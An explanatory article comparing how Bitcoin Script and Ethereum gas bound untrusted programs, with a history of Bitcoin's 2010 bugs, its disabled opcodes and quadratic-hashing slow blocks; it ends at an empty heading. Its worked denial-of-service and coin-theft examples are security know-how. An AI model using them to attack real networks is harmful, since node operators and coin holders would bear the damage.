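# Bitcoin Script and Ethereum gas: two ways to bound programs written by strangers

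## How Bitcoin and Ethereum run programs from strangers

Bitcoin and Ethereum are public ledgers. Thousands of computers keep copies of each, and no company or bank holds a master copy. A programmer using the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin in 2009 as a system for payments. Ethereum followed in 2015, designed to let anyone publish programs that hold and move money. In both systems, users submit transactions, and miners (validators on Ethereum since 2022) collect them into blocks and add the blocks to the end of a chain. A computer that checks every transaction and block for itself is called a node.

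In both Bitcoin and Ethereum, programs arrive in transactions. A Bitcoin payment includes a short program that sets the conditions for spending the coins next. Ethereum's programs, called contracts, can be much longer. They keep their own balances and records and can call one another. Nobody vets the people who write programs for either system. A writer may be careless or may be mounting a denial-of-service attack, which gives nodes so much work that they crash or fall behind.

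Bitcoin protects itself mainly through language restriction. Its programming language, Script, leaves out the instructions that would let a program do harm or run for a long time. Ethereum relies on resource metering, in which nodes count the resources a program uses as it runs, charge the sender for them, and stop the program if it reaches a limit.

### Why every node runs every program

When a block arrives, a node reruns every program in it instead of trusting anyone else's results, and rejects the block if any result is wrong. Nodes must get exactly the same results, because two nodes that got different answers would hold different ledgers from then on. In *Transactions and Scripts*, a forum thread of June 2010, Gavin Andresen asked Nakamoto how Bitcoin's programs worked. Nakamoto replied that he did not want anyone to write a second version of the software, because so much depended on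 nodes "getting exactly identical results in lockstep".

This arrangement is very wasteful by design. Suppose a program takes one minute to run and the network has 10,000 nodes. A data centre would split the job among its machines, but here every node runs the whole job, so the network uses almost seven days of computer time to get an answer that one machine could produce in a minute. Adding nodes makes the ledger harder to corrupt but does not make it faster.

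A block that is slow to check also delays the rest of the network, because nodes check each block before they pass it on, and miners must check it before they can safely build on it. Bitcoin's blocks arrive about every ten minutes and Ethereum's every twelve seconds, so a node that needs longer than that to check each block never catches up. In the talk *Contracts in Bitcoin*, Newbery (2020), an engineer who worked on the Bitcoin protocol, said that as a result either small, weak computers drop out of the network or everybody accepts a limit on the total work the network can do.

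A node cannot, in general, tell a slow program from a quick one before running it. No method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, a result from the 1930s known as the halting problem. If a node runs an endless program to find out, it gets stuck. Bitcoin avoids this by using a language in which every program stops.

### A Bitcoin payment on the stack

Script works on a stack, a pile of data items. Each instruction, or opcode, takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back on top. Andresen (2010) thought "expression evaluator" described Script more accurately than "scripting language", and an ordinary payment supports his view.

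Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob. Bob has a private key, which he keeps secret and uses to make signatures, and a public key, with which anyone can check them. He gives Alice an address, which encodes a 20-byte hash of his public key (a hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from it). Alice's transaction locks the coins with this script, known as pay to public key hash:

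`DUP HASH160 (hash of Bob's key) EQUALVERIFY CHECKSIG`

When Bob wants to spend the coins, he supplies a signature and his public key. A node runs Bob's part first and then Alice's part on the same stack, as Bitcoin Core Academy describes. The top of the stack is on the right:

| Instruction | What it does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| push signature | adds Bob's signature | signature |
| push key | adds Bob's public key | signature, key |
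| DUP | copies the top item | signature, key, key |
| HASH160 | replaces the top item with its hash | signature, key, hash of key |
| push hash | adds the hash that Alice wrote down | signature, key, hash of key, Alice's hash |
| EQUALVERIFY | removes the top two items and fails if they differ | signature, key |
| CHECKSIG | removes both items and checks the signature | true |

A thief who offers his own public key fails at EQUALVERIFY. If he has copied Bob's public key, he passes that check but fails at CHECKSIG, because he cannot produce Bob's signature. CHECKSIG also tests the signature against the details of the spending transaction, so nobody can reuse Bob's signature for a payment to someone else. If the run ends with "true" on top of the stack, the coins move. The locking script is 25 bytes long and performs four operations, apart from pushing data.

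### Why a script must end

The source code of Bitcoin's first release, quoted by Newbery, includes the comment "There are no loops". A loop has to return to an earlier instruction, and Script has no way to do that. The opcodes listed in *script.h*, a source file in Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin software, include IF, ELSE and ENDIF, which let a script skip code ahead, but none for jumping or for calling another script.

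Each instruction moves the node forward in the script, and the node can never pass the end, so a script of L bytes runs at most L instructions. A node can get this bound from the script's length without analyzing what the script does. Authors can imitate a loop by writing out its body repeatedly, but this makes the script longer. Ethereum's designers gave the example of an alternative signature algorithm, which in Script would probably need 256 rounds of multiplication, each written out separately.

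A script that must end could still take a long time about it, since a single opcode can do a lot of work if its data is large. Bitcoin's software therefore sets size limits. No item on the stack may exceed 520 bytes, and the stack may hold at most 1,000 items, which together keep it to about half a megabyte. Older kinds of script may also contain no more than 201 operations besides pushes and may be no longer than 10,000 bytes. The purpose, according to Bitcoin Optech (2019), a newsletter on Bitcoin engineering, was to stop scripts from using too much processor time or memory during checking. (The opcode list still names several operations, CAT among them, that Bitcoin disabled in 2010.)

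The limits on script length and number of operations in older scripts do not apply to Taproot scripts, a newer kind that Bitcoin has accepted since 2021. *BIP 342* (Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020), the specification of Taproot scripts, explains why. In older scripts, each signature check involves hashing the script itself, so a longer script makes every check slower. In Taproot scripts, the time a check takes does not depend on the script's length. A limit on the number of operations is useful only where data could otherwise accumulate while the script runs, and the stack limit already prevents most of that. The length of a Taproot script is limited only by the maximum size of a block, which is 4,000,000 units of weight, Bitcoin's measure of transaction size.

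Wuille and colleagues added one new control, a budget for signature checks. It starts at 50 plus the size in bytes of the data the spender supplies, including the script. Each signature check subtracts 50, and the script fails if the budget drops below zero. Only signature checks count towards the budget because, by their figures, a script with as many checks as it permits takes nearly the same processor time per byte as one packed with other expensive opcodes. A script's length is therefore a fair guide to the processor time it needs only if no opcode does far more work per byte than the others.

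### Gas

Ethereum's contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine, or EVM. Like Bitcoin Script, the EVM has a stack, but it also has a JUMP opcode that can send the program back to an earlier point and a CALL opcode that runs a different contract. With these opcodes, the EVM is Turing-complete, meaning that its language can express any computation, given enough time and memory. That includes endless loops, which Ethereum does not forbid.

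Ethereum limits programs by charging for each opcode in gas, its unit of metered work. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, the most gas the transaction may use, and a price per unit in ether, Ethereum's currency. Ethereum's white paper, the document that first set out its design, gives an example with prices from the original scheme (today's differ). A sender allows 2,000 gas at 0.001 ether each, and the node first sets aside the full 2 ether. The transaction is 170 bytes long and each byte costs 5 gas, which leaves 1,150 gas. The contract then stores one value for 187 gas. The sender gets back 0.963 ether for the remaining 963 gas, having paid 1.037 ether.

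When a program runs out of gas before it finishes, the EVM undoes every change the program made, and the sender still pays the fee. If those changes remained, an attacker could call a contract that pays out a balance and then sets it to zero, and send only enough gas for the payout. The fee prevents attackers from wasting the nodes' time for free.

Calls between contracts draw on the same allowance. If a user calls contract B with 1,000 gas, and B uses 600 and then calls contract C, which uses 300, then B has 100 left to finish with. B can also put a limit on what it passes to C. If C exhausts that amount, the EVM undoes C's work and B may carry on, so a call to an unknown contract can cost B only the gas that B passed along with it. (It can cost B a great deal in other ways, as the investors in a contract called The DAO discovered in 2016.)

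Charging the sender does not by itself look after the other nodes, because one miner collects the fee and all nodes do the work. The white paper has a simplified model in which this comes right on its own. Let a transaction perform k operations and offer a fee of R for each. Let every operation cost any node C, and let the network consist of N miners with equal computing power and no other nodes. A miner has a chance of 1/N of making the next block, so it can expect kR/N from the transaction, and it spends kC on processing it. Including the transaction pays only if

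kR/N > kC, or in other words R > NC.

But NC is exactly what one operation costs the whole network, so miners who care only about their own profit would reject every transaction that pays less than its full cost.

Ethereum's designers rightly did not trust this result. Many nodes do not mine, mining power is far from equal, and some users set out to do damage by looking for programs that burden other people much more than the sender. The designers therefore added a block gas limit, which caps the total gas used by all transactions in a block, however much their senders are willing to pay.

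Until recently, one transaction could take up an entire Ethereum block. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024), an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, suggested capping each transaction at 2^24 (16,777,216) gas, roughly half of a typical block at the time. *Capping Transaction Gas*, an analysis of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would affect a small number of sophisticated users and would have cost each of them less than 0.27 ether over that period. Bitcoinist's *Ethereum Will Impose Gas Limit In Fusaka Upgrade* reported in October 2025 that this would be Ethereum's first limit on a single transaction apart from the block's own limit. The cap took effect with the Fusaka upgrade that December, and nodes now reject any transaction with a higher gas limit and any block that contains one. Base, a separate network built on top of Ethereum, has since adopted the same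 cap, according to its *Execution Engine* documentation.

With the cap in place it is possible to say exactly how long an endless program lasts. Take this one, which is four bytes long:

`JUMPDEST PUSH1 0 JUMP`

JUMPDEST marks a place to which a jump may lead, in this case position 0. PUSH1 puts the number 0 on the stack. JUMP takes the number off again and goes to that position, and the round starts over. The three opcodes cost 1, 3 and 8 gas, so a round costs 12. Every transaction also pays a base charge of 21,000 gas before any code runs. A sender who asks for the maximum therefore has

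16,777,216 − 21,000 = 16,756,216 gas

for the loop, which is enough for 1,396,351 complete rounds with 4 gas to spare. Those 4 buy one more JUMPDEST and one more PUSH1. The next JUMP needs 8, and the program stops there. At a price of one billionth of an ether per unit, the sender has lost about 0.0168 ether. The nodes have executed some 4.2 million very simple instructions, and no one had to work out in advance whether the program would halt.

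Repeating the attack costs the same amount again and uses more of the block's limited capacity. This protection depends on how well each opcode's gas cost matches the work it causes. In 2016, attackers found opcodes that cost little gas but caused a lot of work, which let them take up the nodes' time for little money.

Strictly speaking, a machine that always stops at a limit is not Turing-complete, as word.site's *UTXO vs global state* (2019) points out in disputing the usual description of the EVM. Most writers still call the EVM Turing-complete, by which they mean its language and not any particular run. The same post claims that Script and the EVM can compute the same pure functions if the script can be as long as necessary. That may be right in theory, but in practice the script can be far longer than the EVM code. The loop above fits in four bytes, while writing out its 1.4 million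 rounds would take more than a megabyte, even at one byte a round.

### Whether nodes should compute or only verify

Bitcoin's Script was meant to check conditions on payments, not to be a general computer. Nakamoto told Andresen in 2010 that he had wanted Bitcoin to support escrow, third-party arbitration, payments needing several signatures and other arrangements, each of which would have needed its own code. Script replaced that code with what he called a predicate, an expression that is either true or false. Nodes had to understand a transaction only as far as "evaluating whether the sender's conditions are met". Andresen could see that the language had no loops or pointers, but it still made him nervous because he thought "complication is the enemy of security".

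Developers later turned this into the principle that nodes should verify the results of computation and leave the computing to others. In November 2014 a forum post described Script as verifying computation and not really performing it. Andresen (2014), who knew Nakamoto's design well, called that "a very important concept to internalize", but doubted that Nakamoto had realised it, since Bitcoin Script would otherwise look very different. Andresen's ideal was a system in which outsiders check one short proof that the required computation took place, without repeating it.

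Checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 requires a search, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. If a program awards coins to whoever knows the factors, the claimant can do the search on their own computer, and the program only has to check the answer.

O'Connor (2017) asked in a talk how much a blockchain gives up if its language is not Turing-complete, and looked for the answer in the logic of the 1930s and 1940s. Newbery drew on the same theory, particularly the work of the logician Emil Post. Post's classification starts with conditions in which every "for all x" and "there is a y" ranges over a limited set of numbers, so a machine can always decide them by checking every case. The next class allows an unlimited "there is a y" at the front. A Turing-complete language can recognise exactly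 the conditions in this second class. An example is "there is a number y such that this program outputs yes within y steps". Searching for y might go on for ever, but checking a given y is finite. In a payment, the person who wants the coins has every reason to find the right y and supply it, so nodes need only a language for finite checks.

This argument only partly defends Bitcoin. A finite check can still be very long; in the example, it might mean replaying all y steps. In practice, Script cannot express most finite checks because it has few opcodes and limits items to 520 bytes. It also stores nothing between transactions except whether a coin is spent or unspent. Ethereum's designers complained that Script therefore could not support something as simple as a limit on withdrawals.

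The two camps also disagreed less than their slogans suggested. In *From Smart Contracts to Courts with not so Smart Judges*, a post on Ethereum's official blog, Reitwiessner (2016) compared Ethereum to a court with clever lawyers and a judge of limited computing power. In this comparison, too, heavy computation belongs outside the chain.

Where Ethereum's designers did disagree was on whether leaving out loops gets rid of the need for a meter. They took the option seriously. Of all the contracts they had thought of, they wrote, only one needed a loop, and 26 copies of a single line could replace it. If JUMP went, and if no contract could run again inside its own unfinished call, it might seem that a contract's length would bound its cost, much as it does in Script. Their reply was a chain of 51 contracts:

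- C0 calls C1 twice.
- C1 calls C2 twice, C2 calls C3 twice, and so on down to C49, which calls C50 twice.
- C50 runs one step of a program and records the result.

None of these 51 very short contracts contains a loop or calls back into a contract that is still running. Yet one call to C0 runs C1 twice, C2 four times, C3 eight times, and C50 2^50 times, which is about 1.1 quadrillion. A node that ran C50 a billion times a second would need thirteen days.

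Miners could try to catch such chains by recording the most steps each contract might take and adding up the numbers whenever one contract calls another. According to the white paper, this fails because contracts can create other contracts while they run, so the whole chain might not exist until the program has started. A contract can also work out during the run which address it will call, so a miner may not know in advance which numbers to add. The designers concluded that Ethereum would need the same controls with or without loops, so they might as well keep the loops.

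The argument holds for the design it addresses, an EVM without JUMP but with CALL, but it does not apply to Script. The doubling depends on running the same code twice without writing it twice, which is impossible in Script because no opcode jumps back or runs another script. An author who wants 2^50 steps has to write 2^50 instructions, and a full Bitcoin block has room for at most about four million one-byte instructions. A loop-free Ethereum would still need a meter because its programs can call each other.

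*Standard BIP Draft* (Durback, 2015), a proposal on Bitcoin's developer mailing list, suggested opcodes that would let Script define and call functions. The developer Jeff Garzik answered that specifying such a language was trivial and that the hard part was "the economics of validation", since the only general way to learn what a program does is to run it, on every node. Durback replied that each call would end the transaction and start a new one with its own fee, so an endless loop would eventually run out of bitcoin to pay with. This would meter computation as gas does, but in bitcoin. Another developer, Jorge Timón, then pointed out that each script runs only once against the coin it unlocks, and by the next day Durback had conceded that his original proposal did not fit how Bitcoin transactions work.

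## Bitcoin's bugs of 2010 and the operations it removed

In July 2010, when Bitcoin was eighteen months old, its users learned that a script could crash nodes or take other people's coins. Over the next six weeks, Nakamoto changed the way nodes run scripts, put limits on them, and removed 15 opcodes that Bitcoin still lacks. None of the flaws involved a loop. Bitcoin Wiki's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* lists them by CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of security flaws.

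### A crash and a way to spend anyone's coins

Two bugs were discovered on 28 July on the test network, a separate copy of Bitcoin whose coins have no value. One of them, CVE-2010-5137, involved LSHIFT (OP_LSHIFT in Bitcoin's code), an opcode that shifts a number's binary digits to the left. On some machines, the Bitcoin software crashed when it processed a transaction containing LSHIFT. Since every node runs every script, an attacker could have crashed all the vulnerable nodes with one transaction, but nobody did so on the main network.

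The official description, which OpenCVE (2012) reproduces, dates from two years after the event and mentions only a crash, not its cause. In *BIP 441*, a draft plan to restore the removed opcodes, Russell and Moik (2026) attribute the bug to excessive computing time, which is hard to reconcile with the official description.

CVE-2010-5141 was far more dangerous, because it let anyone spend any coin. Hearn (2013), in *RFC*, a message to Bitcoin's developer mailing list, traced it to the way nodes put scripts together. To check a payment, a node joined the spender's script to the owner's script and ran the result as a single program. The spender's script had to come first, because it puts the signature on the stack. At the time, the opcode RETURN ended a program at once without making it fail. A thief who wanted Bob's coins could therefore supply two instructions, `1 RETURN`, and the node would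 run this:

`1 RETURN CODESEPARATOR DUP HASH160 (hash of Bob's key) EQUALVERIFY CHECKSIG`

(The node inserted CODESEPARATOR between the two scripts to control which part of the text a signature covered.) The node put 1 on the stack. RETURN then ended the whole program before the node reached the instructions that check Bob's key and signature. That left 1 on top of the stack, which counts as true. A more elaborate lock would not have helped, because the node would not have run any of it.

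Nakamoto fixed this in two releases. Version 0.3.5 disabled RETURN on 28 July, and version 0.3.7 separated the two scripts on 1 August, according to *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A node now runs the spender's script by itself, keeps the stack, and starts the owner's script from its first instruction. Only the result of the owner's script counts. A thief who leaves a 1 on the stack now fails at EQUALVERIFY, because the hash of 1 does not match the hash of Bob's key. The separation was the more important step, because without it any other instruction that could end a program early would have reopened the hole.

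Hearn called the flaw "a pretty amazing oversight" in a system that Nakamoto had otherwise designed with great care, and suspected that Script was a late addition, written in a rush. Gas would not have prevented the theft, because the thief's program ran only two instructions and took very little computation. Script's lack of loops did not prevent it either. A restricted language limits what programs can do, but its users still depend on the interpreter, the software that runs the programs, to carry out each instruction correctly.

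### Too many signature checks

The next day's problem was already on the main network, where block 71,036 contained several transactions with large numbers of CHECKSIG opcodes. An ordinary payment needs one. A CHECKSIG takes up one byte of a script but makes a node do far more work than most opcodes, so every node wasted time on the block. This became CVE-2010-5138. The person who made these transactions didn't need a loop because they could write CHECKSIG repeatedly. The length of the scripts limited the number of checks, but that limit was much too high.

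According to Bitcoin Wiki, a new version followed quickly. It caused no trouble on the main network but split the test network, where someone had tried the attack more extensively. OrdinalsBot's *What the f\*ck is OP_CAT?*, a tutorial from a company that helps people store data on Bitcoin, quotes a limit that Nakamoto added to the code on 31 July:

`if (opcode > OP_16 && nOpCount++ > 200) return false;`

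The node counts every opcode except those that push data, and fails the script if the count exceeds the limit. The code compares the old count with 200 before adding one, so older scripts may contain 201 operations.

This capped the signature checks in one script, but a block can hold many scripts. In version 0.3.12, on 7 September, Nakamoto added a limit of 20,000 signature operations for the whole block. BitMEX notes that he added it "in an incorrect way" and that it is still in force in that form. Attackers could still make blocks slow to check by using computationally heavy signature operations, and developers were still dealing with this problem many years later.

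### An overflow outside Script

On 15 August a transaction in block 74,638 created more than 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million to exist. The flaw that allowed this, CVE-2010-5139, often appears in accounts of why Bitcoin removed opcodes.

Bitcoin's software counts money in units of a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin. The transaction spent 0.5 bitcoin and paid 9,223,372,036,854,275,808 units to each of two addresses. The software added the payments up as a signed 64-bit integer, which cannot exceed 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. A sum above that wraps round by 2^64, which is 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, so the total came out as

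2 × 9,223,372,036,854,275,808 − 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 = −1,000,000 units,

or minus 0.01 bitcoin. By this arithmetic the transaction paid out less than it took in and even left a fee of 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 bitcoin. The miner duly collected 50.51 bitcoins for the block instead of the usual 50.

Version 0.3.10 came out with a fix about five hours later. Upgraded nodes rejected the bad block and built a separate chain, which overtook the other one at block 74,691. The bug did not depend on Bitcoin's scripting language. The two huge payments had ordinary DUP HASH160 locks, and the faulty addition involved no opcode.

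### The 15 opcodes

Version 0.3.10 also disabled 15 opcodes, all of which dealt with text, bits or arithmetic:

| Opcodes | What they did | Problem on record when Nakamoto removed them |
|---|---|---|
| LSHIFT | shifted a number's binary digits to the left | the crash of July 2010 |
| CAT | joined two items into one | could build enormous items, until a size limit of 29 July |
| SUBSTR, LEFT, RIGHT | cut a piece out of an item | none |
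| INVERT, AND, OR, XOR | worked on the individual bits of items | none |
| RSHIFT | shifted a number's binary digits to the right | none |
| MUL, DIV, MOD, 2MUL, 2DIV | multiplied, divided or gave the remainder | none |

So the developers removed 13 of the 15 opcodes purely as a precaution. According to *Script*, the wiki's reference page for the language, they feared undiscovered bugs in these opcodes because they had just found the LSHIFT crash and the bugs that let anyone spend anyone else's coins. Hardly anyone can have suffered from the removal at the time, since the opcodes were not in use.

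The fear turned out to be reasonable. In September 2012 a developer with the username maaku documented a bug in AND, OR and XOR as part of *Completely remove disabled opcodes; modify script tests accordingly*. Script keeps the sign of a number in its highest bit, so the hexadecimal byte 81 stands for −1. When the two inputs had different lengths, the software lengthened the shorter one without moving the sign, so adding a zero byte turned −1 into 129. All nodes would have made the same mistake and still agreed on the ledger, but anyone who had locked coins with such a script might have been unpleasantly surprised by the result.

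*EvalScript* (2013) proposed a fix for a more serious kind of error in the code for the disabled opcodes. An overflow check relied on undefined behaviour, meaning that the programming language does not specify the operation's result. Two compilers may then turn the same source code into programs that behave differently, which in Bitcoin could leave two honest nodes with different ledgers.

### When and why Nakamoto removed them

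Accounts of the removal disagree on the date, the release and the reason. Russell and Moik (2026), in *BIP 440*, a proposal for limiting the work that scripts cause, date the restrictions to version 0.3.1 and connect them with the LSHIFT crash. That version cannot be right, because BitMEX puts its first release candidate on 19 July, nine days before the LSHIFT bug came to light, and Bitcoin Wiki's *Consensus versions* lists only a limit on block size for it. Russell and Moik probably meant 0.3.10. A 2025 mailing-list proposal, *New Proposal:String Substring Search in Bitcoin Script*, also attributes the removal to LSHIFT but gives the release as 0.3.10.

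The code history supports 0.3.10. In a reply to Heilman (2023), the developer Greg Sanders identified the change to the code that disabled CAT, and noted that the same change reduced the maximum size of a stack item from 5,000 bytes to 520. OrdinalsBot puts this change two weeks after the operation limit of 31 July, which fits the release of 0.3.10 on 15 August. (The tutorial then gives the date as 31 July again, evidently by mistake.)

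The wiki lists conflicting releases for the first fix to the LSHIFT crash, 0.3.5 in its list of flaws and 0.3.10 in its list of versions. Both could be right if Nakamoto repaired the opcode in July and removed it in August.

BSV Blockchain's *The 2010 Restrictions* gives a different reason for the removal. BSV, or Bitcoin SV, is a rival blockchain whose supporters want to restore Bitcoin's early design. They argue that the value overflow in August showed how little of Script's complexity the small team could review, and so led it to disable everything doubtful. The removal did happen in August, and the overflow may well have decided the timing, but it doesn't explain the choice of opcodes well. The overflow was an error in addition, yet Nakamoto left Script's ADD in place. He had also been tightening Script since late July, well before anyone created 184 billion bitcoins. The July bugs are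 the more likely reason, but nobody can confirm this from what Nakamoto left behind. According to OrdinalsBot, he described the change only as "misc changes" and put no explanation in the code.

BSV Blockchain also lists VER, VERIF and VERNOTIF among the opcodes removed in this change, but BitMEX dates the removal of VER and VERIF to version 0.3.6, on 31 July. They were removed because VER put the version number of the node's own software on the stack, so a script could succeed on one node and fail on another that had not yet upgraded. BitMEX notes that every new release could in principle have split the network.

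The question of who disabled the opcodes reached an English court. Craig Wright, a prominent supporter of Bitcoin SV who claimed to be Nakamoto, complained in evidence that others had disabled important opcodes. In a passage of the judgment headed *opcodes*, the judge observed that Wright seemed unaware that Nakamoto had made these changes. The Bitcoin developers on the other side had pointed to two of the changes, the disabling of 2MUL and the new limit on the size of items.

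### How CAT and DUP fill a computer's memory

The usual explanation for the removal of CAT is that it let a short script use up a node's memory. DUP copies the top item of the stack, and CAT joins the top two items, so the pair doubles the size of whatever is on top. A script that starts with one byte has an item of 2 bytes after one pair, 4 after two, and 2^n after n pairs. Forty pairs give

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 bytes,

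which is more than a terabyte. The script that asks for it is 81 bytes long, with one opcode to push the first byte and 80 for the pairs.

Script's usual protection, that a script can't run more instructions than it has bytes, doesn't prevent this. A script of 81 bytes runs at most 81 instructions, but the later ones handle billions of times more data than the earlier ones. The limit on operations would have done little by itself to remove the danger, though OrdinalsBot credits it with helping. Forty pairs use only 80 operations, and the limit would have allowed 100 pairs.

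Limiting the size of items stops the doubling. On 29 July 2010, Nakamoto introduced a limit of 5,000 bytes, and CAT failed if its result was larger. Twelve pairs give 4,096 bytes, and the thirteenth fails. With the later limit of 520 bytes, nine pairs give 512 bytes, and the tenth fails. The danger to memory was therefore gone 17 days before Nakamoto disabled CAT. BitMEX nevertheless describes the removal as preventing a denial-of-service attack. The first draft of *BIP 347*, a proposal to bring CAT back, also gave memory use as the reason. The published text of *BIP 347* attributes the story to "folklore" and points out that the 5,000-byte limit already existed.

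Nakamoto could have kept CAT and controlled its memory use with a size limit. Removing the opcode also protected nodes from any undiscovered bug in it, which a size limit would not have done.

The exact size of the limit still matters. In *Proposed BIP for OP_CAT* (2023), a mailing-list discussion, Rusty Russell asked whether there was a concrete reason to keep it at 520 bytes. Anthony Towns replied with a script that would be possible without the limit. Ten pairs of DUP and CAT turn a 9-byte item into one of 9,216 bytes, and 990 more DUPs fill the stack with about 1,000 copies, or 9.2 megabytes. The present limit allows about half a megabyte. The script then hashes all the copies, and it needs only about 3,000 opcodes in total, which Taproot permits.

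### Attempts to bring the opcodes back

Nakamoto could remove opcodes quickly because doing so only forbade scripts that nodes had previously allowed. Bitcoin's developers call such a change a soft fork, and nodes that have not upgraded can still follow the chain. Restoring an opcode in its old place is a hard fork because it allows scripts that nodes now forbid, so every node has to upgrade or it will reject the new blocks.

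Developers found that even tidying up was risky. In 2012 maaku proposed to delete the code of the disabled opcodes and treat them like any other unknown instruction. The two cases differ slightly, as this script shows:

`0 IF INVERT ELSE 1 ENDIF`

The 0 sends the node to the ELSE branch, so it never executes INVERT. The script still fails, because a node rejects any script that contains a disabled opcode, even one it doesn't execute. An unknown opcode makes a script fail only if the node executes it, so the script would have succeeded under maaku's change. Andresen rejected the change within twenty minutes, writing that altering the result "in any detectable way is unacceptable" because the chain might split. When maaku objected that no existing software would accept such transactions, Garzik answered that they could still turn up in a block. In May 2013, Andresen deleted the unused code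 in *Remove implementation of disabled opcodes* because he wanted developers to stop sending him fixes for opcodes that nobody could use, but he kept the rule that a disabled opcode immediately fails the script.

Boldyrev (2017), in *A proposal to reintroduce the disabled script opcodes*, suggested restoring the opcodes and defining precisely how they should handle errors. For example, a script that divided by zero should stop and fail, and the text opcodes should check their inputs. This was a sensible answer to the worries of 2010, although programmers could still make mistakes when implementing the definitions.

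The replies on the mailing list dealt mostly with other matters. Hampus Sjöberg thought restoring the old opcodes would take a hard fork, but that a soft fork could add new ones with the same functions once Bitcoin had adopted SegWit, an upgrade then awaiting activation. Peter Todd wanted examples of scripts that needed the opcodes. Ethan Heilman had one for CAT. His payment scheme required a transaction to check ten secret values against ten 32-byte hashes. With CAT, a script could join the hashes and store a single hash of the result, which he estimated would reduce the data from about 320 bytes to 192. He saw little use for most of the arithmetic opcodes, because they accepted only 32-bit numbers and overflowed in strange ways.

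Todd called this exactly the kind of justification that a formal proposal needed. He added that CAT would need a maximum output size, and asked how large an output Heilman required. Heilman needed only 64 bytes but hoped for 512. He also described an alternative opcode that would join any number of items and hash them as it went, without ever holding more than 32 bytes in memory. It could not produce a large item, but he recognised that CAT had more uses.

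Heilman also asked whether Script already limited the size of items. It did, because Nakamoto had set a limit of 520 bytes in the same change that disabled CAT. Six years after asking, Heilman and others posted their draft of BIP 347, which relied on that limit to make CAT safe.

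## What scripts without loops can still cost: slow blocks and stored files

The limits Nakamoto set in 2010 control how many operations a script performs and how large its stack items can be. But CHECKSIG also works on data that never appears on the stack. Each time a node runs the opcode, it has to hash the details of the spending transaction, which can be a megabyte long.

Script has no loops, so every script ends, but a script can still make nodes do a lot of work before it ends and leave a lot of data on their disks. Both have caused problems for Bitcoin. Some valid blocks take minutes to check, and since 2023 users have stored pictures and other files inside scripts.

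### Why twice the inputs mean four times the work

A transaction lists the coins it spends, known as its inputs, and the payments it makes, known as its outputs. Each input usually needs a signature. In an old-style transaction, a node checks a signature in four steps:

1. It copies the transaction and blanks out the scripts of all the inputs.
2. It inserts the locking script of the coin in question.
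3. It hashes the result, and then hashes that hash.
4. It checks the signature against the final hash.

A blanked input takes up 41 bytes: 32 to identify the transaction that created the coin, 4 to say which of that transaction's outputs it was, 1 for the length of the empty script and 4 for a sequence number. If a transaction has n inputs with one signature each, the node hashes about 41n bytes n times, which makes 41n² bytes in all, not counting the outputs:

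1,000 inputs: 1,000 × 41,000 bytes = 41 MB

2,000 inputs: 2,000 × 82,000 bytes = 164 MB

Doubling the inputs doubles the number of signatures and also doubles the data hashed for each one. Developers call this quadratic hashing.

In July 2015 a mining pool called F2Pool filled block 364,292 with a single one-megabyte transaction that had 5,570 inputs. Spammers had been sending tiny payments to wallets with easily guessed passwords, and F2Pool was collecting them, gaining 0.5569 bitcoin. *the megatransaction why does it take 25 seconds* (2015), a post on Rusty Russell's blog, reported that Bitcoin Core needed about 25 seconds for this block, when even 2 seconds for a megabyte was considered bad. By the formula above, each node hashed about 1.27 GB. Bitcoin Core was slowed further because it made a new copy of the transaction for every signature.

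Better software could save the copying but not the repeated hashing. Russell calculated how long the hashing alone would take on his laptop if someone designed the transaction to be slow, with large outputs that the node must hash again for every signature. The worst one-megabyte transaction took 10.9 seconds. Some developers wanted to raise the block size to eight megabytes at the time, and a transaction of that size took over 11 minutes, roughly 64 times as long for eight times the data. (His calculation leaves out the other inputs, although nodes blank only their scripts, so the true times would have been longer still.)

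### How SegWit fixed the problem for new coins

*Transaction Signature Verification for Version 0 Witness Program* (Lau and Wuille, 2016), known as BIP 143, changed what a signature covers. Bitcoin adopted the new method in 2017 as part of the SegWit upgrade. A node now hashes the list of inputs and the list of outputs once each and keeps the results. For each signature, it hashes a short message that contains those results and the details of one coin.

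In an ordinary SegWit payment this message is 182 bytes long, however many inputs the transaction has. A thousand signatures therefore need 182,000 bytes of hashing, plus about 40,000 bytes for the shared list of inputs. The total is 0.22 MB, compared with 41 MB under the old method, and two thousand signatures need only twice as much.

The new method applies only to SegWit coins; non-SegWit coins keep the old one. Extending the new method to them would have been a hard fork, because nodes that had not upgraded would have rejected the new signatures. It would also have broken signatures that people had already made for later use. Anyone can still create non-SegWit coins, including someone who wants to make a slow block.

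### The slowest block known today

The transaction of 2015 had one signature per input, but a locking script can contain many CHECKSIGs, and each one makes the node hash the transaction again. The limit of 20,000 signature operations per block, which Nakamoto added in September 2010, doesn't prevent this for the simplest old-style coins, because it counts the CHECKSIGs in the locking scripts that a block creates but not those in the older scripts that the block runs. An attacker can create the scripts over several blocks, staying within the limit each time, and then run all of them in one later block.

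The Bitcoin developer Antoine Poinsot looked for the worst block someone could build this way. In *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival*, a forum thread about his research, he reported one that took about 10 minutes to check on his laptop with a 2022 Intel processor. At a conference, another developer showed nearly the same block taking 29 minutes on an older server. Since a block is due about every ten minutes, the laptop would only just keep up with a series of such blocks, and the server would fall further behind with each one.

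Preparing such an attack takes many earlier blocks, and the coins in them must have no real protection, so anyone could take them before the attacker uses them. Protecting the coins properly reduces the effect by about 40%, which would bring the laptop's time down to about 6 minutes.

Poinsot worried more about a milder attack. A miner could give up some fees to make room for the preparation, then delay its competitors by about a dozen seconds with every third block it finds. While they check that block, the miner works on the next one. Twelve seconds is only 2% of the average time between blocks, but Poinsot found that under some conditions the attack could turn a profit, in which case the miner could keep doing it without losing money.

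### Limiting signature checks instead of removing opcodes

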